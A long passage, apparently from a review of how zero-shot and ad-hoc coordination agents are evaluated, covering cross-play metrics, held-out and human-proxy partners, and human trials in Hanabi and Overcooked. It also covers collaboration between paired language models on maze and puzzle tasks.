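| Value decomposition networks | 23.8 | 8.1 | 9.2 | – |
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD + AUX | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.9 | 15.3 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| SAD + AUX + Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
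| SAD + Any-Play | 21.6 | 13.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 |
| SAD + AUX + Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

(The first three methods supplied the partners for the one-sided score, so they have none of their own.)

Off-Belief Learning scored highest when agents trained with the same algorithm were paired, and lowest in both wider tests. Its agents all converge on nearly the same policy, so they play very well together, but their training doesn't prepare them for an agent that gives hints by a different convention. Adding Other-Play to SAD + AUX raised the same-algorithm score by 4.4 points but didn't improve the score in either wider test.

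Any-Play's lead of 14.2 to 13.1 could easily depend on a few training runs, since there were twelve agents per version. Lucas and Allen report standard errors of at most 0.02, but those reflect the number of games, not the number of training runs.

Lucas and Allen found a correlation of only 0.24 between ordinary cross-play scores, which pair agents trained with the same algorithm, and scores between algorithms. This suggests that the first hardly predicts the second, but nearly all of the result comes from one method, Off-Belief Learning. Recalculating from the table without it gives a correlation of about 0.95. The other eight methods are fairly similar to one another, and 74 of the 104 existing agents use SAD, which Off-Belief Learning doesn't. For most methods, cross-play between algorithms therefore largely meant playing with similar agents. Ordinary cross-play may predict success with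 related agents quite well, but its predictions may still be badly wrong for an unusual agent.

### Similar partners cooperate better

Yu and colleagues measured how closely an agent's test partner resembles the partner it trained with. They let the agent play with the test partner and counted how often the training partner would have made the same move in the same situation. If the test partner's policy is $\pi_o$, the training partner's is $\pi_p$, and the games contain $n$ decisions, the similarity is

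$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\pi_o(\tau_i) = \pi_p(\tau_i)\right],$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two policies choose the same action after history $\tau_i$ and 0 otherwise.

Researchers trained ten agents with each of three self-play algorithms and tested all 900 pairings. Scores rose almost linearly with the similarity of the partners' policies, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91 for the three kinds of agent. This helps explain why agents trained with the same algorithm score higher together, since they tend to act alike. A high score between agents trained with different algorithms may therefore come from similar policies rather than skill at handling unfamiliar ones.

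An agent can still learn to play better with partners less like itself. Yu and colleagues trained agents in ordinary self-play for 400 rounds, then replaced a fifth of the partner's moves with random ones for another 100 rounds. For agents using value decomposition networks, this raised the score with partners trained by the same algorithm from 7.70 to 11.38, and with partners trained by other algorithms from 9.97 to 12.14. Scores also rose for the other two algorithms, though SAD's score with same-algorithm partners rose by only about half a point.

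### A later test with both scores

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports both the score within each algorithm and the one-sided score, because each has a weakness. The first pairs agents that may have implicit knowledge of their partners because the same algorithm trained them, and the second relies on a selection of other algorithms, which cannot represent every possible unfamiliar partner.

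ScaPT trains an agent with a pool of partners that share most of one neural network. Each partner has its own small output layer, and training rewards the partners for choosing different actions in the same situation. Without this reward, the partners soon became nearly identical. Sharing the network saves memory, so designers can use a larger pool.

For the one-sided score in two-player Hanabi, Hui and colleagues used 40 partners trained by four self-play methods. Each method that trains with a partner pool had a pool of five partners.

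| Method | Within algorithm | One-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 3.96 | 7.68 |
| Other-Play | 14.94 | 13.48 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 23.80 | 3.80 |
| TrajeDi (partner pool) | 15.95 | 14.13 |
| MEP (partner pool) | 20.09 | 15.64 |
| ScaPT (partner pool) | 20.77 | 15.95 |

Off-Belief Learning agents again did very well with each other and poorly with other methods' agents. The three methods with partner pools had the highest one-sided scores, but their standard errors, about 3 points, were too large to tell which of the three is best. Larger pools didn't always help. In the five-player game, ScaPT's one-sided score rose from 6.18 with two partners to 11.35 with five, but was 11.39 with eight and fell to 9.10 with fifteen.

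One-sided scores from different studies aren't comparable, even for the same game. Lucas and Allen tested SAD + AUX as a method, whereas Hui and colleagues used it as one of four sources of partners. Off-Belief Learning scored 1.0 in the earlier study and 3.80 in the later one. Some of the 40 partners were easy for almost every agent to play with and others were hard, so choosing different partners would shift all the scores. Evaluators who report a one-sided score should therefore list the partners and give the results for each.

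### Do designers who agree on a rule need the wider test?

If designers agree on a learning rule, as in Treutlein and colleagues' formal version of zero-shot coordination, their agents will never be paired with agents trained by another rule. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* states this assumption explicitly and therefore leaves out cross-play between algorithms. On this view, Off-Belief Learning's one-sided score of 1.0 is not a failure, and neither is the zero that an agent scores when it pulls the odd lever with a self-play partner.

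Lucas and Allen reply that real partners aren't guaranteed to use the same algorithm. A delivery company can't assume that the robots in a customer's warehouse were trained with Off-Belief Learning, however good the method is. Researchers have also proposed many rules for zero-shot coordination without settling on one, so even designers who want their agents to cooperate with strangers may choose different rules.

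Both arguments are sound, and which score matters depends on how likely the agreement is. Suppose a designer is choosing between Off-Belief Learning and SAD + AUX + Any-Play for Hanabi, using Lucas and Allen's scores. With probability $p$, the partner also uses Off-Belief Learning, and otherwise it is an ordinary self-play agent. Off-Belief Learning then has an expected score of $24.2p + 1.0(1-p)$. If SAD + AUX + Any-Play scores about 7.4 with either partner, which is a guess for the Off-Belief Learning partner, Off-Belief Learning is the better choice when $p$ exceeds about 28 per cent. In an industry with a common standard, $p$ might well be that high, but it probably wouldn't be for a single company releasing an agent into an open market.

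A low one-sided score can also mean that no single policy suits all the partners because they are incompatible with each other, as self-play partners are in the ten-lever game. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) concede in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination* that, at least in Hanabi, it may be unreasonable to expect one algorithm to do well with every expert partner. They conclude that agents should be able to learn about a partner over several games.

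### Learning about a partner over several games

*Few-shot coordination* lets the agent carry what it learns from one game into the next with the same partner, which zero-shot coordination does not allow. An agent that starts badly but improves quickly may be more useful than one that starts slightly better and never changes.

Nekoei and colleagues measure this with *adaptation regret*, the total number of points an agent loses while getting used to a partner. For agent $i$ and partner $j$ over $T$ games, it is

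$$R_T(i,j) = T\,C_j^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{ij}^t\right],$$

where $C_{ij}^t$ is their score in game $t$ and $C_j^*$ is the best score possible with that partner. In their main experiments, they set $C_j^*$ to 25, the maximum in Hanabi.

The ranking can depend on the number of games. Suppose agent A scores 2 in each of its first ten games and 20 in every later one, while agent B always scores 12. B has the lower regret after 20 games (260, against 280 for A), but A has the lower regret after 40 (380, against 520 for B). Nekoei and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the scores at several points during adaptation as well as the total.

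They tested five kinds of agent, each with five fixed-policy partners. They chose partners that could score well with some teammate but scored badly with each other, so that one convention wouldn't suit them all. During adaptation, every agent continued training by independent Q-learning, whatever algorithm had produced it.

All the agents needed millions of games to adapt to a partner trained with a different algorithm or network, far more than any person would play with them. Off-Belief Learning eventually reached the highest scores, but plain independent Q-learning lost fewer points at first. With the most varied set of partners, the two started level. Independent Q-learning was ahead after 20,000 steps of adaptation, but Off-Belief Learning had overtaken it by 200,000. The algorithms adapted less well with Other-Play than without it.

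Changing the training settings helped. Collecting fewer games in parallel, for instance, let the agent update its policy more often per game. But even carefully tuned agents needed at least thousands of games. None had been trained to adapt, and all adapted by slowly changing the weights of a neural network. The experiment therefore shows that agents skilled at zero-shot coordination don't necessarily adapt quickly, but it doesn't show that fast adaptation is impossible. The CooT method mentioned earlier, for example, needs no retraining.

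### Pairing different language models

Language models can adjust to each other in conversation, without retraining. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Two agents each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move but could communicate however they liked, for up to 50 turns. A third model read the conversation and extracted the agreed route.

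The score is the share of the shortest route that the pair completed. If the shortest route has eight steps and the pair stops two steps from the goal, it scores 0.75. A pair that ends farther from the goal than it started gets a negative score.

Most models could solve at least part of a maze alone, and half solved almost every maze when they saw the full map. Davidson and colleagues also gave a single model both half-maps to check whether the split information was itself the problem, and this lowered the scores of about a third of the models. Two copies of a model can misunderstand each other despite their identical training, and almost all the models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than they had alone. This *collaboration gap* compares working alone with working in a team, so it differs from the self-play to cross-play gap.

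In a conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one copy gave positions as row and column while the other read them as column and row. Neither detected the mismatch because the start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), are the same in either order. Their shared language didn't prevent the error because it allows several equally natural ways to describe a grid.

Davidson and colleagues then paired different models. A mixed pair usually scored no higher than the stronger model did with a copy of itself, and the score depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 spoke first, it typically defined a coordinate system and asked for the missing information, but when it spoke second, it partly copied its partner's less precise style.

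When two copies of a weak model held a conversation, having o3 write just the opening message was enough to improve it. Bringing in o3 after two weak models had started helped less. Pairs of different models also disagreed more often than copies of the same model, whose odds of disagreement were 0.6 times as high.

A few results didn't fit the general pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher with Gemini 2.5 Flash and with GPT-4.1 than either of those models did with a copy of itself, although the differences were within the margin of error.

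In a follow-up with 32 kinds of puzzle, Sun, Wang and colleagues (*The Collaboration Tax*, 2026) paired GPT-4.1 nano with each of three stronger models. The models could usually solve these puzzles alone, so low team scores mostly reflect problems in working together. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.352 when paired with a copy of itself.

| Stronger model | With its own copy | Mixed pair, stronger model first | Mixed pair, GPT-4.1 nano first |
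|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.731 | 0.732 |
| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.706 | 0.756 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.802 | 0.728 | 0.718 |

The mixed pairs' scores were all closer to the stronger model's score than to the weaker model's. Speaking first gave the stronger model no consistent advantage, and the pair with GPT-5 did better when the weaker model started. The advantage that Davidson and colleagues found may therefore depend on the models or on the maze task. Evaluators should test both orders, just as they test both seats in a game.

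Sun and colleagues also found that better instructions recovered about 38 per cent of what pairs of identical models lost by working together. The instructions told agents to state only facts they had, ask their partner for missing ones, combine both views, and check the answer independently. In zero-shot coordination, separate designers could agree on these general ideas, but both agents here received the same wording, so the experiment doesn't show whether two designers who wrote their own versions would see the same benefit.

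Pairs of different models are hard to judge when the models struggle even with their own copies. In *GPTNT*, Parekh, McCallum and colleagues (2026) used a video game in which one player sees a bomb and the other has the instructions for defusing it. They call pairs of different models "other-play", which here doesn't mean Hu and colleagues' learning rule. Models spent more of the game communicating when their partner was a different model. But in real time, none of the five models tested defused any of ten bombs with a copy of itself, while pairs of people defused 2.8 on average. When the researchers stopped the clock while models were thinking and used bombs with a single puzzle, the best model succeeded 39 per cent of the time with its own copy and the weakest 11 per cent. With scores that low, a mixed pair may fail because the models can't play the game, so an evaluator needs easier tasks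 or stronger models to test whether the partners are incompatible.

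## Testing with held-out partners and with people

When researchers test agents across algorithms, they usually use whatever partner agents they already have. A household robot will work with people, so its maker needs to test it with *held-out partners*, which played no part in training or tuning the robot and should behave roughly as its customers will. An evaluator can train such partners, write them by hand, build imitations of people from recorded games, or recruit people.

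Wang and colleagues found that self-play agents from new seeds are often too similar to an agent's training partners to count as held-out. Methods such as Fictitious Co-Play train an agent with a pool of self-play partners, and a second pool with different seeds behaves much like the first. An agent trained with one pool therefore has an advantage when the evaluator tests it with the other.

### Training partners with private preferences

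The private bonuses in *ZSC-Eval*, Wang and colleagues' toolkit, rest on the assumption that a designer can describe a real partner's habits with a reward function. The designer lists events in the game and gives each one a weight. A test partner then trains on the reward

$$r_{\mathbf{w}}(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) = R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) + \sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t),$$

where $\phi_j$ is 1 if event $j$ has just happened and 0 otherwise. The other player, which receives only $R$, learns an approximate best response to this partner.

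In Overcooked, for example, the weight for delivering a soup is either 0 or −20. A weight of −20 cancels the 20 points that the game awards for a soup, so the partner gains nothing by delivering one but still receives 20 points when the other cook does. This gives it an incentive to fill the pot and leave the delivery to the other cook. Other weights encourage or discourage fetching onions, picking up plates or standing still.

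Each partner has preferences about at most three events, which rules out the strangest behaviour. The sum also includes the game's reward, so that the partner has a reason to help. The toolkit produces up to 194 candidates this way and discards any that can't complete a delivery even when paired with their own best response.

### Choosing partners that need different responses

Many of the candidates are near-duplicates. If 25 of 30 test partners left deliveries to the other cook, an agent could score well just by being good at deliveries. Choosing the partners whose behaviour differs most doesn't fully solve this, because partners can behave differently and still call for the same response. For example, a cook who wanders about and a cook who stands in a corner both leave the other cook to make the soup alone. The toolkit therefore compares the best responses to the partners.

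For each candidate, it counts how often the best response triggers each listed event during a game. The counts form a vector $\theta_i$, and the products $K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j$ form a matrix whose determinant measures how varied a set of best responses is. For two vectors of length 1, the determinant is

$$\det K = 1 - (\theta_1 \cdot \theta_2)^2.$$

For two partners, the determinant is 0 if their best responses do the same things in the same proportions, 0.36 if the dot product of the vectors is 0.8, and 1 if the best responses have no events in common. Checking every possible set of partners would take too long, so the program samples sets, favouring those with large determinants, and keeps the best one it finds. The determinant is always 0 when a set has more partners than there are listed events, so a designer who wants many partners needs to list at least as many events.

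To represent less skilled partners, the toolkit then adds an earlier version of each chosen partner, saved when it earned about half as much reward with the best response as the final version does.

### Dividing by the best response's return

A low return may mean that the tested agent cooperates badly or that its partner is a poor cook. Wang and colleagues separate the two by dividing the agent's return with a partner $\rho$ by the return of that partner's best response:

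$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{J(\pi, \rho)}{J(\mathrm{BR}(\rho), \rho)}.$$

Suppose an evaluator tests two agents with a slow partner and a skilled one.

| | Return with slow partner | Return with skilled partner | Average return | Average normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 80 | 240 | 160 | 1 |
| Agent X | 60 | 120 | 90 | 0.625 |
| Agent Y | 20 | 180 | 100 | 0.50 |

Agent X gets 60/80 = 0.75 with the slow partner and 120/240 = 0.50 with the skilled one, for an average of 0.625. Agent Y gets 0.25 and 0.75, for an average of 0.50. X has the higher normalised score, but Y has the higher average return because it does better with the skilled partner, where more points are available. Which average to use depends on the purpose. A restaurant that sells the soup should care about the total, while a robot maker that wants every customer to be well served should prefer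 the normalised score.

Wang and colleagues combine the scores using the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. This makes the result less sensitive to flukes, but it can also hide failures. An agent that scores 0 with one partner and 0.8 with three others has an interquartile mean of 0.8, the same as an agent that scores 0.8 with all four. If failing with a few partners would be a serious problem, the evaluator should report the lowest quarter separately.

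In a football game in which three players attack together, the best method averaged only 0.40 goals per episode, but its normalised score was 0.81. Self-play agents averaged 0.09 goals, with a normalised score of 0.20. Normalising hardly changed the ranking of the methods, and the confidence intervals of the top five overlapped.

In Overcooked, current methods also had lower normalised scores with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones. Training with a larger pool of partners helped less with the experts, possibly because the pools contained too few kinds of skilled play.

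### How well the toolkit predicts results with people

To check the toolkit, Wang and colleagues recruited 152 people and kept valid data from 145. Each person played one-minute games of Overcooked with seven agents on each of two layouts, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each agent. The published comparison ranks five of the methods, including Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) and self-play. The other three are HSP, which trains with partners that have private rewards; MEP, which rewards a partner pool for varied actions; and COLE, which repeatedly adds partners to cover weaknesses in its pool.

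| Layout | Tested with | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination ring | People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| | ZSC-Eval partners | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| | Imitations of people | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| | Self-play partners | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Counter circuit | People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| | ZSC-Eval partners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
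| | Imitations of people | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| | Self-play partners | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

Testing with the toolkit's partners gave the same ranking as testing with people on one layout, and swapped two neighbouring methods on the other. With only five methods, these correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Self-play came last with every kind of partner, and placing it last while ordering the other four methods at random would give an average correlation of 0.50 with the human ranking. The results do suggest that self-play partners are a poor substitute for people on the counter circuit, where COLE came first with self-play partners and fourth with people.

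HSP, one of the tested methods, may also have had an advantage even with partners it had not trained with, because it creates its training partners in almost the same way as the toolkit creates its test partners. It ranked first in 48 per cent of the toolkit's comparisons in Overcooked. People ranked it first on the counter circuit but third on the coordination ring, so the toolkit may somewhat overrate it.

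### Results with a more varied set of partners

*JaxAHT* combines partners from several sources for Overcooked, Hanabi and a grid game about collecting food. Some follow hand-written rules, such as an Overcooked cook that specialises in onions or a Hanabi bot that avoids any play that might lose a life. Others come from four training methods. Overcooked and the food game also have partners that imitate people, and those for the food game are based on 1,299 games played by 180 participants.

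*JaxAHT* controlled for tuning more carefully than most comparisons of methods. It tried up to 140 combinations of training settings for each method and game, and gave competing methods equal amounts of training. It chose the settings using a separate set of partners that appeared in neither the training nor the final test. If the test partners had been used to choose the settings, the choice could have favored settings that happened to suit them, and those partners would no longer have been held out.

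No method came first in every game, but Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and ROTATE did best overall, and each came first in at least one. Fictitious Co-Play's strong result is surprising because researchers designed several later methods to overcome its limitations. Earlier comparisons may have partly reflected how well each method was tuned.

Methods that explicitly try to infer what kind of partner they have did well in Overcooked but poorly in a small version of Hanabi. The researchers suggest that such inference is most useful when partners take different roles. In Overcooked, for example, a cook whose partner fetches onions should handle the plates, and vice versa. Inferring the partner's type made little difference in the food game.

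### When an agent beats the best response

By definition, no agent can do better with a partner than that partner's best response, so a score normalised by the true best response can't exceed 1. Finding the true best response is infeasible in large games, so in *JaxAHT* the researchers estimated it. They trained an agent with each partner separately, paired all these agents with all the partners, and recorded the highest return for each partner. Some agents did better than these estimates and scored above 1.

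The estimates were sometimes too low, probably because some partners are hard to learn from. An untrained agent may almost never see a soup delivered if its only partner mostly waits for help. An agent trained with a varied pool of partners already knows how to make soup and only has to adjust to this partner.

Underestimates can change which agent looks better. Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example had found a response that earned only 100 with the skilled partner, although 240 was possible. Agent X would score 0.75 and 1.20, averaging 0.975, and Agent Y would score 0.25 and 1.80, averaging 1.025. Y would then rank above X even though neither agent had played differently.

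For each partner, the researchers raised their estimate of the maximum return to the highest return any agent had reached. This brings all scores down to 1 or less, but the true maximum may still be higher. It also means adding a strong new method to the comparison can lower the scores of the old ones. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw returns and the estimates they divided by, so that others can recalculate the scores when someone finds a better response.

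### Partners that sabotage strangers

Training partners to be as different as possible can produce partners that learn to lower the return when paired with unfamiliar teammates. BRDiv, one of the methods that supplies partners for *JaxAHT*, trains a set of partners together with a best response to each. To find partners with different conventions, it rewards high returns when a partner plays with its own best response and low returns when it plays with another partner's best response.

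Suppose two such partners have ordinary but different conventions. They score 200 with their own best responses and 120 with each other's, a difference of 80. Now suppose each partner blocks the pots unless its best response first puts an onion on a particular counter. Placing the onion lowers the score by 5 points, so they score 195 with their own best responses and 0 with each other's, a difference of 195. Training therefore favours the sabotage.

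An agent that cooks well still fails with these partners because it doesn't know the signal. A test that includes them therefore partly measures luck, and an agent that trains with them may learn habits that are useless with cooperative partners.

CoMeDi counters sabotage by also training partners in situations that arise when two conventions partly clash, and rewarding them for cooperating there. ROTATE creates partners with which the current agent falls furthest short of the best response. This could also encourage sabotage, which ROTATE tries to limit by measuring the shortfall from each state of the game. ZSC-Eval avoids the main cause of sabotage because it never rewards partners for failing with a stranger.

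Before using a generated partner, an evaluator can check it for sabotage by pairing it with several competent agents and watching the games that go badly. A saboteur stops helping or gets in the way even when it can see what its teammate needs, while a partner with an unusual convention keeps working towards the goal as it understands it.

### Agents that should learn from earlier games

Tests with held-out partners can also show whether an agent improves as it plays more with the same partner. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this in *OvercookedV2*. In *in-context* reinforcement learning, a sequence model receives the history of play as input and is supposed to adapt its actions without changing its weights. Because the history can include earlier episodes with the same partner, this is few-shot coordination.

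The researchers recorded learning agents as they improved with 80 trained partners, then trained the models on these records. One model, Algorithm Distillation, learned to predict the improving agent's next action. Another, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, learned to predict what an expert would do with the same partner. The researchers tested the models with four families of hand-written partners, ranging from cooks who contribute very little to cooks who can do the whole job.

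Neither model did clearly better than choosing actions at random. On familiar layouts, the two models averaged 8.1 and 7.4, while random play averaged 7.4. On new layouts, they averaged 2.6 and 6.9, compared with 8.0 for random play. Scores stayed flat over 100 episodes with the same partner. Larger models and longer histories brought only modest or inconsistent gains. A third method, trained to maximise return directly, did no better.

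The averages mostly reflect how capable the partners were. On one ring-shaped layout, both models scored 40 with the most capable family and random play scored 38.8. With the least capable family, the models scored 0 and random play scored −1.3. On another layout, the models scored −18.0 and −23.4 with the least capable family while random play scored 0, so acting on what they had learned lowered their scores. The flat scores are good evidence that the models didn't adapt to these partners. Judging how much they could have gained would require a best response for each family.

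### Twenty people and two Hanabi bots

Hu and colleagues tested two Hanabi bots with 20 members of a board game club, who knew the game but weren't experts. One bot had trained with Other-Play and the auxiliary task, and the other was an existing self-play bot. The researchers picked both bots by their cross-play scores. Each person played one game with each bot and was told nothing about either bot. The order alternated between participants. Both bots played the same 20 shuffled decks with different people, so neither got easier cards.

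| | Average score with people | Standard error | Games lost to three misplays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play bot | 15.75 | 1.23 | 45% |
| Self-play bot | 9.15 | 1.18 | 85% |

The Other-Play bot scored higher on 15 decks, tied on 2 and scored lower on 3. If the two bots were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about 4 times in 1,000. Teams kept their points after a third misplay. If games with a third misplay had counted as 0 and every other game had been perfect, the Other-Play bot would have averaged 13.75 and the self-play bot 3.75.

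The self-play bot lost most of its games with people, although it had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seed. That score would have made it look like a promising partner. Its cross-play partners had the same code and network design, so they could share conventions that no person had ever seen.

Hu and colleagues call cross-play a "cheap proxy" for play with people. They argue that a method whose own runs can't cooperate with each other is unlikely to cooperate with anyone else, so a high cross-play score is necessary but not sufficient. The trial confirms that a high score isn't sufficient, but it can't show whether one is necessary, because neither bot had a low score. The trial also used only one bot of each kind, and the bots differed in other parts of their training, so it can't show how much of the difference was due to Other-Play.

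People also find it hard to play with strangers. In a later Hanabi trial, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two AI agents outscored human experts when playing with a varied group of people. The experts, each with more than 500 hours of play, did better than the agents when their partner was another expert. Each group played few games, so these comparisons are uncertain, but they show that a human benchmark depends on who the partners are.

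That trial was also designed to hide which players were bots. Everyone had a random username, and the bots waited before each move, with longer waits when the choice of move was less certain. Without the delay, people could have recognised the bots by their speed and played differently with them.

### Imitations of people in Hanabi

Trials with people are slow and hard to repeat exactly. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) instead offer *human proxies*, which are agents trained to play like people. The researchers started from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on a public website.

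The simplest kind of proxy learns to predict what a person would do in each situation. Such agents are fragile because one mistake can lead to a position that rarely occurs in human games, where the agent has few examples to imitate and makes more mistakes. When these agents played with copies of themselves, they scored 0 in 11 to 18 per cent of two-player games and 66 to 76 per cent of three-player games.

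Dizdarević and colleagues therefore continued training them by self-play with a penalty for moving away from human play. The training program minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\mathrm{PPO}} + \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{imitation}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{proxy}}\big),$$

where $L_{\mathrm{PPO}}$ is the usual PPO training loss. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the proxy's action probabilities are from those of the imitation agent, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. The finished proxies scored 0 in fewer than 0.4 per cent of games.

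The proxies were slightly worse at predicting people than the agents they started from. The two-player proxies' first choice matched the human move 63 per cent of the time, against 66 and 71 per cent for those agents. The proxies used hints about as often as people did. These checks compare the proxies with recorded games, and Dizdarević and colleagues leave games between proxies and people to future work.

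To stop designers from training against the proxies, the researchers keep them on a server. A designer registers an experiment in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games. The researchers also released 3,079 human games for designers to learn from. These are some of the first two-player results:

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to an imitation agent trained on the released games | 19.41 | 20 |
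| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Independent PPO | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the human conventions explained | 9.91 | 0 |
| Imitation agent trained on the released games | 2.12 | 0 |
| Proxies with their own copies | 22.76 | 23 |

A third misplay reduces the score to 0 here, so these results aren't comparable with those of the 2020 trial. Other-Play had a median of 19 but a mean of 13.91 because many of its games ended in 0 under this rule. The language model DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games. It averaged 5.43 without an explanation of the conventions, but in the three-player version it had the highest score of any competing agent, 14.62. Off-Belief Learning didn't take part in that version.

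Off-Belief Learning came first without using any human data, although it scored just 1.0 with self-play agents in Lucas and Allen's tests. A plausible reason is that its agents rely on the literal content of hints, which people also use, while self-play agents often give hints a private meaning.

The proxies imitate one community of experienced Hanabi players. Everyone in the recorded games followed some version of the conventions popular on that website, although players combined them in different ways. Members of a local board game club may never have heard of these conventions, so doing well with the proxies doesn't show that an agent can play with all Hanabi players.

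### Two more tests with people in Overcooked

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) vary the task during training and keep a single partner. Their agents train in self-play across a huge number of automatically generated kitchens. An agent that memorises one division of labour will fail in the next kitchen, so the agents have to learn more general ways of working together.

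A small game shows why this could help agents work with unfamiliar partners. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid and earn a reward when they stand on different green squares, but agents from separate self-play runs can both head for the same one. Jha and colleagues moved the players and the green squares before every training episode. Paired with partners from other runs on a grid not used in training, their agents had a normalised score of 0.931. A player that responded perfectly to its partner would have scored 0.955.

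When playing Overcooked with people, the agents scored higher than agents trained with partner pools, and participants rated them above all the other agents in the study. A partner who stays out of the way may be pleasant to work with but deliver few soups, so ratings can differ from scores. In Wang and colleagues' study, however, people's rankings of the agents generally agreed with the scores.

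Kang and colleagues tested their state-blocking method, in which partners learn to avoid certain states, with 40 people. Each person played 35 one-minute episodes, one for each combination of seven methods and five layouts. The agents came from five training runs per method. Participants didn't know which method they were playing with, and the order varied so that no method benefited from people's practice in earlier episodes.

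The state-blocking agents scored higher than all the others tested, including those trained with the cross-environment method, on all five layouts, both with people and with imitations of people. They also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for smooth cooperation. Agents generally scored lower with people than with other AI agents, partly because some participants had little experience of the game.

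Kang and colleagues divided each score by what ordinary self-play agents earn with their own partners on the same layout. Every method on a layout has the same divisor, so normalising doesn't change how the methods rank there. Normalised scores can exceed 1. On the coordination ring, self-play agents earned 287 with their own partners, while state-blocking agents earned 316 with partners from other runs, a normalised score of 1.10.

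The state-blocking method also scored highest in cross-play between seeds and in tests with partners from other methods, so its success with people can't show which of those two tests better predicts such success. An evaluator would learn more by pairing people with methods that the two tests rank differently. The 40 participants played 200 episodes with each method, but five training runs are too few to rule out rarer conventions.
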